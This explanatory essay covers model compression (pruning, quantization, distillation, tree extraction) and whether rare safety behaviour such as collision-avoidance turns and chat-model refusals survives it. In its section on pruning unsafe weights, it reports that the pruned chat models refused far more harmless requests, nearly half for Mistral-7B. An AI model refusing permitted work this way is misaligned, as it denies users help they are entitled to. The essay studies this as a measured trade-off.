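# Simplifying learned policies and classifiers while preserving rare safety-relevant behaviour

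## How models are made smaller, and why rare behaviour needs its own check

Model compression turns a trained machine-learning model into a smaller one that does nearly the same work. Engineers use it on both classifiers and policies. A classifier maps an input to one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a filter marks a message as harmful or harmless, and a camera system reports a pedestrian or an empty road. A policy maps the current state of a system to an action, then does the same in the next state. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action a turn of the wheel. A chat model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most classifiers and policies are now neural networks, which compute their output using millions or billions of stored numbers called weights.

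A smaller model can match the original on almost every input and still lack behaviour that is rarely needed, such as an evasive turn, an alarm, or a refusal to help with a dangerous request.

### Why engineers shrink models

Large networks use a lot of memory, time and energy. On the chips considered by Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, fetching one 32-bit number from external memory took 640 picojoules, while adding two such numbers took 0.9. At that rate, a network with a billion connections, run 20 times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far too much for a phone. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts storage by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*.

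Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that were evaluated. Often a third party makes the copy with a single command, and people usually check only its capability afterwards.

Another reason to simplify a policy is to make it easier to prove mathematically that it never does a particular thing. Such a proof is very hard to obtain for a large network and much easier for a small, regular structure such as a decision tree.

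### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, on the reasoning that a tiny weight adds little to a neuron's weighted sum. Han and colleagues trained a network, removed every connection whose weight was below a threshold in magnitude, and then retrained the remaining weights so they could make up for the missing ones. They set each layer's threshold to a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

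Pruning reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million while the error rate barely changed (42.78% before, 42.77% after). This took several rounds of pruning and retraining; a single aggressive cut gave only a fivefold reduction without loss of accuracy. Retraining mattered even more, because without it accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections were left, rather than about a tenth.

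Pruning by size removes every weight below a threshold, regardless of which inputs the weight matters for. This includes small weights that matter only in an emergency, and retraining can restore their effect only if the retraining data contain something like that emergency.

Deleting scattered weights also leaves a table with many zeros, which many processors cannot use to run faster. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) states that papers on pruning routinely understate this problem. Engineers who need speed often remove whole neurons or layers instead, which is a coarser method.

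### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight and stores it with fewer bits. With b bits there are only 2^b possible values, so the method lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. Nagel and colleagues give the standard formula. For a weight w, a step size s and a whole-number offset z:

q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

ŵ = s · (q − z)

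The device stores the integer q and computes with ŵ. The clamp sets any value beyond the ends of the grid to the nearest end.

For example, 4 bits give the integers 0 to 15. With s = 0.1 and z = 8, a weight of 0.337 is divided by 0.1 to give 3.37, which rounds to 3, and adding 8 gives q = 11. Converting back gives 0.1 × (11 − 8) = 0.3, an error of 0.037. For weights within the grid's range, the error is at most half a step, here 0.05. A weight of 0.92 would need q = 17, which is clamped to 15, so it comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.22. A larger step would reduce this clipping by covering a wider range, but it would round weights within the range more coarsely.

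For that reason, practical formats use a separate step size for each small group of weights. The default 4-bit format in Kaya's experiments uses groups of 64. It takes up 4.5 bits per weight, because each group also stores its own scale and offset.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher). The usual recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier produces a raw score aᵢ for each label i, and a function known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

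pᵢ = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives three labels the scores 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, and a student could score well by learning the top label and ignoring the rest. At T = 4 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student also has to learn how much probability the teacher gives each wrong label. The ratios between these probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned about which inputs are alike.

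The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms, where CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly q predicts p:

loss = α · CE(correct label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · CE(teacher at T, student at T)

The softened term is multiplied by T² because its gradients shrink as 1/T². Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight on the correct labels. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

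"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs at a temperature of 20.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports a test in which every example of the digit 3 was removed from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of the errors arose because the bias for the label 3, a constant added to that label's score, was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the errors on threes to 14. The student had therefore learned a good deal about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits, but the low bias made it answer "3" too seldom.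 I would be careful about extending this result to refusals or alarms, since emergencies may not resemble one another in the way digits do.

### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature of the state with a cutoff ("is the ball left of the paddle?"). *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for turning a neural policy into such a tree.

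VIPER works in rounds. It first runs the original policy, records each state it reaches and the action it takes there, and fits a tree to these pairs. In each later round, it runs the latest tree, records the action the original would take in every state the tree reaches, adds these pairs to the data and fits a new tree. It runs the tree because a tree that makes a small mistake drifts into states the original never visits, and the data would otherwise have no examples of those states. Before each fit, VIPER resamples the data so that states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward appear more often. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

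The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on the video game Pong (given positions and speeds rather than pixels), on a toy version of Pong, and on balancing a pole on a cart. However, a tree that is small for a solver can still be large for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although one can always trace the rules behind a deep tree's action, no human could work through the tree unaided.

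For language models, developers mostly use the other three operations, often in combination. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) treats storing weights in 4 bits as the most common form of quantization, and tests pruning at 50% of the weights. Training a new student from scratch takes too much compute at this scale, so developers commonly prune the original, then distil the unpruned original into the pruned model. For small devices, *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) describes pipelines that combine pruning with 8-bit quantization, including one that made its models about ten times smaller.

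### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which the simplified model gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. A simplified model can be about as accurate as the original and still give different answers on many inputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They differ on 1% of inputs if the better one only corrects some of the other's mistakes, but on 19% if their mistakes never coincide.

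In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that high fidelity, meaning close agreement between student and teacher, is hard to get even when the student is large enough to match the teacher. They distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, which could in principle have copied it exactly. Agreement on test images stayed far below the 99% that a much simpler network reached on handwritten digits. In some runs the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two sometimes disagree.

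A smaller model that behaves differently from the original may suit someone who only wants good answers. This is a problem for safety, because the tests used to approve the original apply to the smaller model only to the extent that the two behave alike. A high agreement figure should also be discounted somewhat, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Stanton and colleagues note that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs.

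Fidelity is still an average. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is critical, meaning that a wrong action there does far more harm than elsewhere. If a simplified model agrees with the original on 99.9% of a million inputs, it disagrees on 1,000, which could include all 100 critical ones. If the original was right on those 100 and the smaller model is wrong on every one, these errors lower its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

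The same 99.9% agreement is also compatible with no loss of critical cases. If the disagreements fell at random, we would expect them to affect a tenth of one critical input, so probably none. Overall agreement can rule out the loss of every critical case only if it is above 99.99%. Otherwise, we need to know which inputs the disagreements fall on.

### Three kinds of rarity

Some situations rarely happen, such as a child running out from behind a parked van or two sensors failing together. The data used for retraining or distillation therefore contain few or no examples of them, and an average over those data gives them almost no weight.

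Sometimes the situation is ordinary and only the right output is rare. For example, the original model may decline a question about household chemicals that resembles thousands of harmless ones. The many similar examples make the smaller model more likely to give the usual answer instead. The missing threes in the MNIST test show that a model can become much less likely to give a particular output while keeping most of its ability to distinguish the inputs that call for it.

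Other cases are rare only in the test set. A public chatbot may receive harmful requests every day, while an exam-style benchmark contains none. von Rad and colleagues observe that much of the literature on compressing language models measures next-word prediction and factual recall, neither of which would show that a compressed model had stopped refusing harmful requests. This kind of rarity is the easiest to fix, because it only requires a different test.

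### Comparing two models on the same inputs

The basic way to find lost behaviour is a paired comparison, which runs the same inputs through the original and simplified models and sorts the results by what each model did. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 harmful requests, of which the original refuses 920. Each build is one simplified copy of the original.

| | Both refuse | Only the original refuses | Only the build refuses | Neither refuses | Shift in refusal rate | Churn |
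|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 870 | 50 | 40 | 40 | −1 point | 9% |
| Build B | 830 | 90 | 0 | 80 | −9 points | 9% |

Shift is the net change in the refusal rate, and churn is the share of requests whose result changed in either direction. Build A lost 50 refusals and gained 40, so its rate fell only from 92% to 91%. Build B lost 90 and gained none, so it had the same churn but a larger shift. The usual statistical check is a McNemar test, which ignores the requests on which the original model and the build agree and checks whether losses and gains are equally likely. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would occur about a third of the time, and a split of 90 to 0 would almost never occur.

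Real comparisons often look like build A. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 paired results from public evaluations and found that typical churn was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

However, churn alone doesn't show damage. Kaya forced three small chat models to begin their replies to harmful requests with a few compliant words, then compared each model with its 8-bit copy, a very mild compression. The verdict on the reply changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, but no model's net shift between refusing and complying was distinguishable from zero. Many of these replies were borderline, so a small change to one early token could turn the rest of the reply either way. Kaya therefore tests the net shift and reports churn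 only as context.

That seems right for borderline chat replies. It is less reassuring for a vehicle, because an evasive turn gained on one road does not help the people on the road where one was lost. Singh stresses that failing to detect a shift does not prove there is none, since a test can be too small to detect it.

### Five views on the risk

The simplest view is that a smaller model that agrees closely enough with the original overall will also keep its rare behaviour. Some researchers hold that compression damages performance on rare cases before common ones, so good averages hide the loss. Others think developers can avoid the loss by focusing the smaller model's training on the cases that matter. A stricter approach is to simplify the policy into a form that can be checked mathematically, then prove that it is safe over a whole range of states. The last approach is to accept that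 the small model will sometimes fail and use a larger model for the doubtful cases.

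## The view that overall agreement with the original is enough

On this view, a developer who has shown that a simplified model closely matches the original overall does not need to check its rare behaviour separately, because rare and common behaviour depend on much of the same computation. A network that steers one aircraft away from another has to estimate the other's distance and how fast it is approaching. It needs the same estimates in the far more common states where no turn is necessary, so damage that removed the turn should show up in those states too. If so, the few disagreements left after careful compression would be scattered across states, and rare behaviour would be affected no more often than common behaviour.

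### Spare capacity

Trained networks can usually lose a lot of precision and many of their weights before average performance suffers. The ninefold pruning of AlexNet is an early example, and language models behave similarly. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports average scores on four question-answering tests for several small models. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered the average by 0 to 0.3%, and storing them in 4 bits lowered it by 1.0 to 2.6%. Combining 8-bit storage with removing 30% of the weights, followed by a recovery step, changed the average by −1.1% to +0.5%.

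Larger models also lose little accuracy when compressed. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that three different 4-bit methods lowered the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, from 79.3% to about 78%. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* describes a much bigger study by Kurtic and colleagues, with over 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format reduced accuracy by less than the measurement noise, 8-bit integers lowered it by 1–3%, and 4-bit weights often did about as well as 8-bit ones. There is also some direct evidence on safety, since refusals do not weaken in some 4-bit builds.

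The amount of spare capacity depends on the method, though. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit models mostly stayed within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy, but five of the six 4-bit methods it covers substantially reduced accuracy on most tasks.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu score table

The best case for this view comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

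Its designers used dynamic programming, which computes the long-run value of each action in each state, to produce a large table of scores. Seven quantities define a state: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the nearest state in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score. Because the sensors are imprecise, it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in.

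The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still held five scores for each of 120 million states and took up over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a version below about 120 MB, so that it could run on older avionics hardware and avoid the cost of certifying new equipment. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states. A neural network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 MB.

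The obvious way to train such a network is to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the table's. However, the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies some errors by a penalty factor m:

loss = m · (network's score − table's score)²

The value of m is 4k when the network's score for the best advisory is too low, k when its score for any of the other four advisories is too high, and 1 otherwise. The constant k is greater than 1, and the factor of 4 compensates for there being four other advisories for every best one.

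Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at −2.0 and "clear of conflict" at −2.3 (these numbers are invented). One network gives −2.2 and −2.1, so it no longer advises the turn. Another gives −1.8 and −2.5, so it still advises it. Both have a squared error of 0.04 on each score, so ordinary training would penalise them equally. The asymmetric loss is 0.2k for the first network and 0.08 for the second.

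The network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with ordinary squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. Overall, it disagreed with the table in 2.02% of states. Even with the asymmetric loss, then, turn advisories changed about three to five times as often as advisories in general, which is some evidence that disagreements are not scattered evenly.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network nevertheless had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. It also gave slightly fewer alerts and reversed the direction of its advice less often. It was slower, though, because it needed 50 times as much computation as looking up the table.

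Julian and colleagues first tried to speed up the network by pruning, removing 2% of the connections at a time and retraining after each cut. The policy error had doubled by the time 60% were gone, and at 80% the policy changed drastically. The changes were scattered across the whole range of states. A network only just large enough for its task can evidently spare a much smaller share of its connections than AlexNet can.

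They then divided the table into 45 subtables, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each subtable got its own network of about 11,000 parameters. The total size stayed about the same, but the system had to run only one small network for each state, which made it 3% faster than the table.

### Repairing the fit

Julian and colleagues tested the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters, using an updated table that was less prone to split alerts. A split alert is one that the system interrupts with a clear-of-conflict advisory before the danger has passed.

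| | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After the first repair | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After both repairs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set had 25% more near collisions than the table and gave an alert in about 10 fewer encounters out of every 100, even though the small networks appeared to match the table well in plots of the advisories.

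One cause was a sudden jump in the scores. If an alert was already in progress and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their current courses, the table subtracted a penalty from the score for the "clear of conflict" advisory. Far from the intruder, the penalty reduced that score from about 0 to −15 or lower, and it stopped abruptly at the 4,000-foot threshold. A neural network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it fits such a jump badly, and fitting it can make the scores elsewhere less accurate. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the system calculate it separately in flight from the aircraft's positions and velocities. The fit improved even in states where the penalty had never applied.

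The other cause was the asymmetric loss, which rewards a wide gap between the best advisory's score and the others. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight so that an alert does not end too early, for example by making a weak turn or "clear of conflict" less attractive after a strong turn. These adjustments were often too small to close the gap, so the fix was to apply them before determining which advisory the loss should favour.

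After both repairs, the networks were slightly better than the table on every measure except reversals. If each encounter counts equally, the table had 1,472 near collisions and the final networks had 1,451. This gap is too small to show that the networks are safer, but it fits Julian and colleagues' more modest conclusion that the networks perform as well as the table.

Compression also seems to have corrected some of the table's mistakes. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advice changes in steps, while the network's scores vary smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. In another, it avoided a near collision by turning the opposite way from the table.

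ACAS Xu is good evidence that a policy can shrink about a thousandfold and keep its safety performance in simulation, but it is weaker evidence that overall agreement is enough. The loss gave extra weight to choosing the right advisory, and most of the simulated encounters required an alert. The first set of networks appeared to match the table, but the simulations showed that they had lost alerts.

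Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, also described the early results as a dramatic saving in memory without compromising safety. They added that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not prove that a continuous network had no faults. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later found collisions even under ideal assumptions.

### A theorem about pruning and robustness

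Another argument for trusting simplification is that it can make a policy less sensitive to bad inputs. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this for an adversary that can change what a policy observes by a distance of at most ε, without changing the true state. The robustness gap is the policy's expected total reward without an adversary minus its expected total reward against the worst possible one.

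The theorem covers feedforward networks that output either a probability for each of several actions or the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Pruning here means setting individual weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. The proof has four steps:

1. An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues limits the robustness gap to α times the largest change that the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant α depends on the largest single reward and on γ, the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count.
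2. The change in the action probabilities is at most c times the change in the network's raw output, where c is 1/4 for a choice among separate actions and depends on the spread for a normal distribution.
3. The raw output can change by at most L · ε. To get L, Pedley and colleagues multiply together a measure of the size of each layer's weights, along with a constant for each activation function.
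4. Setting a weight to zero can never increase the measure for its layer, so L after pruning is no larger than L before it.

Together these give:

robustness gap ≤ α · c · L · ε

For example, if a layer has one output and two weights, 3 and 4, the measure is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Deleting the 3 lowers it to 4.

Pruning therefore cannot raise an upper bound on the gap, but it can increase the gap itself. For example, a network might have two hidden units that both pass on the input s when it is positive, and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so the adversary cannot affect it. If we delete one of the two output weights, nothing cancels the remaining unit, and the output changes with s. L falls from 2 to about 1.4, even though the network has become more sensitive. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that a tighter version need not fall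 with pruning, but the title and abstract make the stronger claim that pruning never makes a policy less robust.

The bound is also very loose at the settings used in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and a spread of 0.1, α · c is about 79,000 times the largest single reward. The total discounted reward must lie between −100 and +100 times that reward, so the robustness gap can never exceed 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only when L · ε is below about 0.0025. At ε = 0.05, the smallest value in the experiments, L would have to be below 0.05, and a network that insensitive would hardly respond to its surroundings.

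In the extreme case, every weight is removed from the network. L is then 0, and the bound correctly guarantees a robustness gap of 0, because the network's output depends only on its biases (the constants added in each layer). An aircraft controller like this might advise "clear of conflict" in every state, and would then never avoid a collision. An adversary could not make it perform worse by changing its observations, because it doesn't use them.

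Pedley and colleagues do account for lost skill in another theorem, which compares the pruned policy with any reference policy:

shortfall of the pruned policy under attack ≤ shortfall of the original without attack + cost of pruning + α · c · L · ε

L is now the value for the pruned network. Pruning does more damage when the deleted weights are larger and when the network's outputs respond more strongly to changes in its weights. This does limit the damage, but the limit is based on an average over the states that the original policy visits, so an emergency that occurs once in a million steps contributes almost nothing to it. An evasive manoeuvre may also require a sharp change in output between two similar states, which a lower L restricts.

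Pedley and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which earn reward for moving forward. They pruned the policies gradually during training and tested them against four kinds of attack, with five training runs per setting. Training continued between cuts and could enlarge the remaining weights, so the theorem did not guarantee that even the bound would fall over a whole run. Hopper's robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were removed, HalfCheetah kept its normal performance until about 70% were removed, and Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

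Across the tasks, they report that pruning raised reward under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of the unpruned policy, but the detailed results are less consistent. For each pruning method, they picked the "sweet spot", the amount of pruning with the best average of normal and attacked performance. Even there, one method left Walker2d with 0.81 times the unpruned policy's reward under the worst attack. When they looked only at the worst training run for each attack, the same method averaged 0.22 times the unpruned baseline. The paper's text puts Walker2d's sweet spot at around 30–50%, but its results table gives 70% for two of the four methods.

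### Pruning aimed at unsafe output

Pruning can also remove a fault on purpose. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* that chat models keep small groups of weights from early training that produce harmful replies, even after later training teaches the models to refuse. They set out to find and delete these weights.

The method starts with replies from the model itself, which a separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labels safe or unsafe. Each weight's score is its magnitude multiplied by the strength of the signals reaching it while the model produces a reply. Weights that score high on unsafe replies and low on safe ones become candidates for deletion. The method removes 10% of the weights in the part of the network with the most candidates, recalculates the scores, and repeats until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone. The best version follows several sequences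 of deletions at once and keeps those that make unsafe replies less likely without making safe ones less likely.

Utility in the results below is a rating of helpfulness from 1 to 10, which another language model assigned.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit copy | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
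| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe replies fell sharply, but in most of these models part of the drop probably comes from refusing more of the requests that look suspicious. Mistral-7B went from refusing about a quarter of harmless requests to nearly half. In the Llama 3 model, however, both unsafe replies and over-refusals fell.

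The unsafe rates may also be somewhat too low. Si and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if Llama Guard 4 flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. That list includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer could count as safe. Llama Guard 4 catches only 69% of unsafe content in its developer's tests. It had also labelled the examples that guided the pruning.

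This kind of pruning has a different purpose from pruning for size. It removes about 3% of the weights and leaves the model's speed unchanged, whereas a developer who wants a smaller model may remove half of them. Unlike this method, magnitude pruning selects weights without regard to what they do. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in a single pass, spread uniformly across the network, unsafe replies fell only to 11.2% and utility dropped to 2.70. Even a small cut can do a lot of damage if it removes the wrong weights. Finding the right ones required labelled examples of the behaviour, which overall agreement does not provide.

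## The view that compression loses rare cases first

Compression changed ACAS Xu's turn advisories several times as often as its advisories in general, even though the training loss favoured the right advisory. On this view, that is normal because compression tends to preserve behaviour that applies to many examples at the expense of behaviour that applies to only a few. Average accuracy therefore barely changes even when accuracy on particular kinds of input falls.

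### Thirty networks for each level of pruning

The view owes much to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and compared the groups, because two image classifiers trained in the same way from different random starting weights disagree on some images. Comparing one original with one compressed copy would mix the effect of compression with this chance variation.

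Their largest experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gradually removed the smallest weights during training until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights were gone. They lowered the precision of the quantized networks after training and did not retrain them.

In one test, Hooker and colleagues subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on a given class, which removes the general decline. They then used Welch's t-test to check whether the average result differed between the compressed and uncompressed networks. If overall accuracy falls by 4 points, a class that also falls by 4 points does not count as affected, but a class that falls by 12 points does. A class whose accuracy stays the same also counts as affected, because it has gained relative to the average.

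The other test compared predictions on individual images. An image counted as a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common prediction among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common prediction among the 30 uncompressed networks. The definition does not use the correct label, so an exemplar can be an image that pruning made the networks get right.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes that changed relative to the average | Exemplars among 50,000 test images |
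|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% pruning, overall accuracy fell by about 4 points, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than that. Some classes gained accuracy, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Fixed-point 8-bit quantization, which also does the arithmetic in integers, affected 119 classes.

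The smaller counts in the table are weak evidence that compression had an effect. A class counted as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or lower, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance alone. The 58 classes for 16-bit numbers and the 68 for 30% pruning are close to that. The exemplar counts also have a baseline above zero. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars, more than 30% pruning did. If those networks were trained separately, as the method section describes, two groups of 30 uncompressed networks would also produce roughly 2,000 exemplars. The excess at 90% pruning would then be about 3,000 images, or 6% of the test set.

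The effect was also much weaker on CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten classes. Accuracy changed significantly for one class at 30% and 50% pruning, none at 70%, and two at 90%. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such an easy task.

Pruning reduced accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 69.49% to 64.12% on artificially brightened photographs, and from 42.23% to 25.29% on photographs with impulse noise, which resembles the speckle from a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor is a rare condition that matters for a camera system, and a test on clean images would miss most of this loss.

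### What the exemplars look like

The exemplars were already hard for the uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.81% of the 90% exemplars correctly, against 81.20% of the other images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars.

| Description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
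| Several objects in view | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Abstract picture, such as a cartoon or painting | 5.76% | 3.43% |

These descriptions weaken the claim that compression destroys something valuable. When a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one answer to the other loses nothing. When the label is wrong, a pruned network that no longer reproduces it may have improved. However, most exemplars were not mislabelled, and telling two similar species of crab apart is a skill that pruned networks lost more often.

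The link to rarity is also less direct than the usual summary suggests. ImageNet's classes are all of broadly similar size, so the 637 affected classes were not rare. Some kinds of image within a class might be rare, though, such as paintings or photos taken from an unusual angle. Hooker and colleagues also say that exemplars contain more than their share of uncommon attributes, which they studied using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Some of their CelebA figures are inconsistent. At 90% pruning, exemplars make up 16.17% of the images and have an accuracy of 50.41%, so overall accuracy would be below 92% even if every other answer were correct. The same table gives it as 94.10%.

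### A loss that counts every example equally

The simplest explanation for why compression loses rare cases first is that training usually minimizes the average loss over all examples. Suppose a training set has 9,900 common examples and 100 rare ones, and a pruned network no longer has enough weights to fit both well. Lowering the loss by 0.1 on every common example reduces the average by 0.099, while lowering it by 5 on every rare example reduces the average by only 0.05. Retraining will therefore use the remaining weights to fit the common examples.

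Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, show how this imbalance can do harm even without retraining. They divide the data into groups and derive a limit on how much pruning can raise the average loss of a group a:

extra loss of a ≤ Gₐ · d + ½ · Cₐ · d² + a remainder of order d³

Here d is the distance between the original weights and the pruned ones. Gₐ is the length of the group's gradient, which measures how steeply its loss changes when the weights change. Cₐ is the largest curvature of that loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Every group has the same d, so differences between groups must come from Gₐ and Cₐ.

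A small group tends to have a larger gradient. Training stops where the gradient of the average loss is zero, so with two groups, the gradients must cancel when each is multiplied by its group's share of the data. In the example above, 0.99 times the common group's gradient cancels 0.01 times the rare group's, so the rare group's gradient is 99 times as large. A small change in the weights can therefore increase the rare group's loss far more than the common group's.

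The argument has gaps. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and the difference between them hardly matters. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the damage, and it works best when the weights change only slightly, which is not the case when pruning removes 90% of them.

Experiments by Tran and colleagues partly support the explanation. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort faces in the UTKFace dataset into five ethnic groups. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or even rose on the largest group, which had 42% of the images, but fell drastically on the smallest, which had 7%. The smallest group was also much harder for the unpruned network to classify, so size may not be the whole cause. In a test on a small network, the gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 points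 at 30% pruning to 13.4 points at 90%, even though no step was taken to protect the weaker groups.

### Rare examples that a network has to memorise

Another explanation starts from a theory in Feldman (2019), *Does Learning Require Memorization?* A learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model gives that label but a model trained without the example probably would not. Feldman argues that such memorisation is often necessary, because real data have a long tail of unusual instances and a training set may contain only one of each kind.

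A collection of bird photographs might include 1,000 images that each show an odd variant found nowhere else in the collection, such as an albino crow. A network cannot learn a general pattern from one image, but it can store the image as an exception, which gives it some chance of recognising the next albino crow. If such variants make up 5% of future photographs, a network that does not store exceptions will misclassify most of that 5%.

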